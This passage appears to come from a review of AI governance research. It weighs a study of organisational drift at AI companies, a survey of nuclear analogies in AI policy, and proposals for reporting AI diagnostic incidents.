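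The paper examines three well-documented disasters, which, as it acknowledges, can't show how often drift ends in failure. Suppose 90 percent of organisations that have a disaster show all four mechanisms, but so do 80 percent of those that avoid one. Finding all four at an AI company would then multiply the odds of disaster by only 90/80, or about 1.1. The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry examined. That supports the claim that they are general, but it also suggests that many organisations have them for years without a catastrophe.

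Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell drift from learning. Changes to a company's safety policies should follow new safety information if the company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is drifting. The test is sensible, but it will be hard to apply when a safety incident and a rival's release happen in the same month.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most deal with the early control of nuclear technology, rivalry between states or international agreements. Hatz concludes that the comparison can help even where the two fields differ greatly, because it provides concepts and examples of failed policies to avoid, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Finding that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI is also useful. The choice of works probably favours this conclusion, because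 people who think the comparison is worthless have little reason to draw lessons from it.

The works closest to accident investigation concern safety regulation within a country. Hatz describes this newer group as quite optimistic, but the review cites only one study on incident reporting, by Ortega. Ortega recommends that developers decide in advance which events they will report. For AI diagnosis, these could include any wrong diagnosis that someone acted on or caught just in time. The reports would need to cover what people concluded as well as what the system did. After Davis-Besse, staff at other plants needed to know about the operators' mistake at least as much as about the valve.
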